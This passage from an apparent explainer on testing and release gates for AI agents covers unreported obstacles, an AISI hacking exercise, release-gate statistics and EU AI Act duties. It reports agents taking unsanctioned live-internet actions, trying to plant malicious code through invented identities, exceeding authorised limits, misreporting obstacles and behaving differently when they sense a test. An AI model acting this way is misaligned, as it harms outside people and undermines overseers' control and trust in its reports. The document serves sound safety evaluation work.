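OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce the omissions. Instructions are quick to change and don't require retraining, but these are part of Codex. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the models became available simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's interface for outside developers. A company that builds its own agent on these models writes its own instructions, so it should test for unreported obstacles itself.

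The system card assesses dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement against thresholds that OpenAI calls High and Critical. For unreported obstacles, it compares the new models with the previous one. The comparison shows that the new models leave obstacles unreported more often, but not how often this would have had to happen to stop the release. An outsider can't tell from it whether the models met a fixed standard for release or whether people weighed the good results against the bad.

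Releasing a model with a known weakness can be reasonable if the model is better overall and added instructions correct the weakness. The team should then test the model with those instructions, since that is what users will get.

Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on Astra was mostly negative. By this account, the model solves very hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted, and often does more than the task required. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company needed to do more to make its models pleasant to work with. People who comment on a new model are not a random sample of its users. Their complaints also don't contradict OpenAI's results, because a model can take fewer improper actions and still misread what people ask for.

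### A test that reached real people

Testing can do harm if the agent can reach the outside world. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to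 accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents ran on virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. This isolation protected the institute but not people outside it. It also didn't keep the runs separate, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. A fresh virtual machine doesn't remove what an earlier run left on an outside website. The nine runs are therefore not independent, so dividing nine by 43 doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

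In some runs, a mistake in the task's instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also exceeded the task's limits in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The actions began on July 25. AISI discovered them on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding network restrictions and monitors that can block an action during a test.

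In October, AISI published an investigation of why the model had behaved this way. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often judged such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much their behaviour would improve outside a test. Anthropic published its own assessment in October, in which it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

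A team therefore shouldn't rely on the model's judgement to contain a test. The airline should connect its agent to a copy of the payment system, block messages to real addresses, and confirm that every test has a permitted solution.

Developers can also create new tests in response to incidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

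A model can also endanger outsiders before its public release, once the company's own staff start using it. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Reports of employees' beliefs are not a substitute for the test results behind them, but they are a good reason to have a gate before internal use as well.

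### Whether a gate prevented harm

Surveys and case reports can't easily show whether release gates prevent harm. When a gate blocks a version, customers never use it, so nobody learns whether it would have harmed them. A version that passes and causes no problems might have been just as safe without the gate. Comparing companies in a survey can't settle the question, because those that test heavily may also have better engineers or less dangerous agents. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a company that blocked a good version by mistake may never find out.

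The airline could get better evidence by running its gate on old versions whose faults customers have since revealed. The share that the gate blocks would show how well it detects bad versions. The airline would also have to include old versions that worked well, since a gate that blocks everything would otherwise score perfectly. The tests would have to come from sources other than the complaints that revealed the faults, or the results would overstate how well the gate detects bad versions.

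When the airline releases a new version, it can randomly assign customers to the old or the new agent and compare the results. This measures the new version's effect on real customers, but not the effects of versions that the gate blocked.

### Building a release gate

A gate can combine fixed checks, statistical thresholds, a comparison with the current version, human review and a gradual release. For the airline, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

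| Part | Rule | If the version doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory checks | No change to a stranger's booking in 300 runs | Block |
| Threshold | The whole 95% interval for the pass rate is above 85% | Block if the whole interval is below 85%, otherwise test further |
| Comparison | At most 2 points worse than the current version, with 95% confidence | Test further or block |
| Human review | People read every failed critical run and a sample of the passes | Correct the agent or the test, and run the tests again |
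| Staged release | 1% of chats, then 10%, then all | Return to the old version |

Mandatory checks must stay out of any average score. Passing them doesn't rule out rare failures, since an agent that changes a stranger's booking in one out of 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without doing so. The booking tool should therefore also refuse such changes.

It is better to require evidence that any drop in performance from the current version is small than to block a new version only if it is significantly worse. A small number of runs rarely gives a statistically significant result, so under the second rule a worse version is more likely to pass if the team tests it less.

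Suppose the current version passes 90.0% of runs and the new one 89.5% on the same 500 tests, and the tests' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With five runs of each test, the airline can be 95% confident that the true pass rate has fallen by less than about 1.6 points, so the new version meets the rule. With one run of each test, it can only be confident that the fall is less than about 2.9 points, so it has to test further. Under the weaker rule, the new version would pass in both cases.

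The airline also needs the fixed threshold because small declines can add up. Five successive versions could each be 1.5 points worse than the one before and still meet the comparison rule, for a total decline of 7.5 points.

Human reviewers can stop a release for a reason that no test covers, but they should not be able to quietly waive a failed mandatory check under deadline pressure. If the airline allows exceptions, a named person outside the team should approve each one and give a written reason.

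A staged release limits how many people a missed fault can affect. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and made it more widely available over the following days. If the airline has 50,000 chats a week and the new agent handles 1% of them, a serious error that occurs in one chat in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in those 500 chats. At 10%, or 5,000 chats, the chance is over 99%. The error would then affect about five customers in a week, compared with 50 after a full release.

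This works only if the airline notices the error, for example with a program that compares user ids after every change to a booking. A staged release also doesn't make a fault less serious for the customers it affects, so it can't replace the mandatory checks.

Each extra condition makes the gate more likely to block a good version. A good version with a 95% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions would fail the gate 19% of the time, so the airline should calculate this failure rate before it sets the rules.

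### Testing duties in EU law

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some agents, to test each system before putting it on the market or into service. They must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose.

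High-risk uses include decisions about hiring, admission to education and a person's creditworthiness. The loan-approval agent that Huo and colleagues use as an example would probably count as high-risk if it assessed individuals, but an agent that adds bags to bookings probably would not.

Article 9 contains no numbers, so the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds and has to be able to defend them as appropriate. A bank could not simply report an average pass rate after the fact, but it would still have to decide what rate of wrong refusals is acceptable and how many runs are enough to show that the actual rate is lower.

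The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2027, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in those products.
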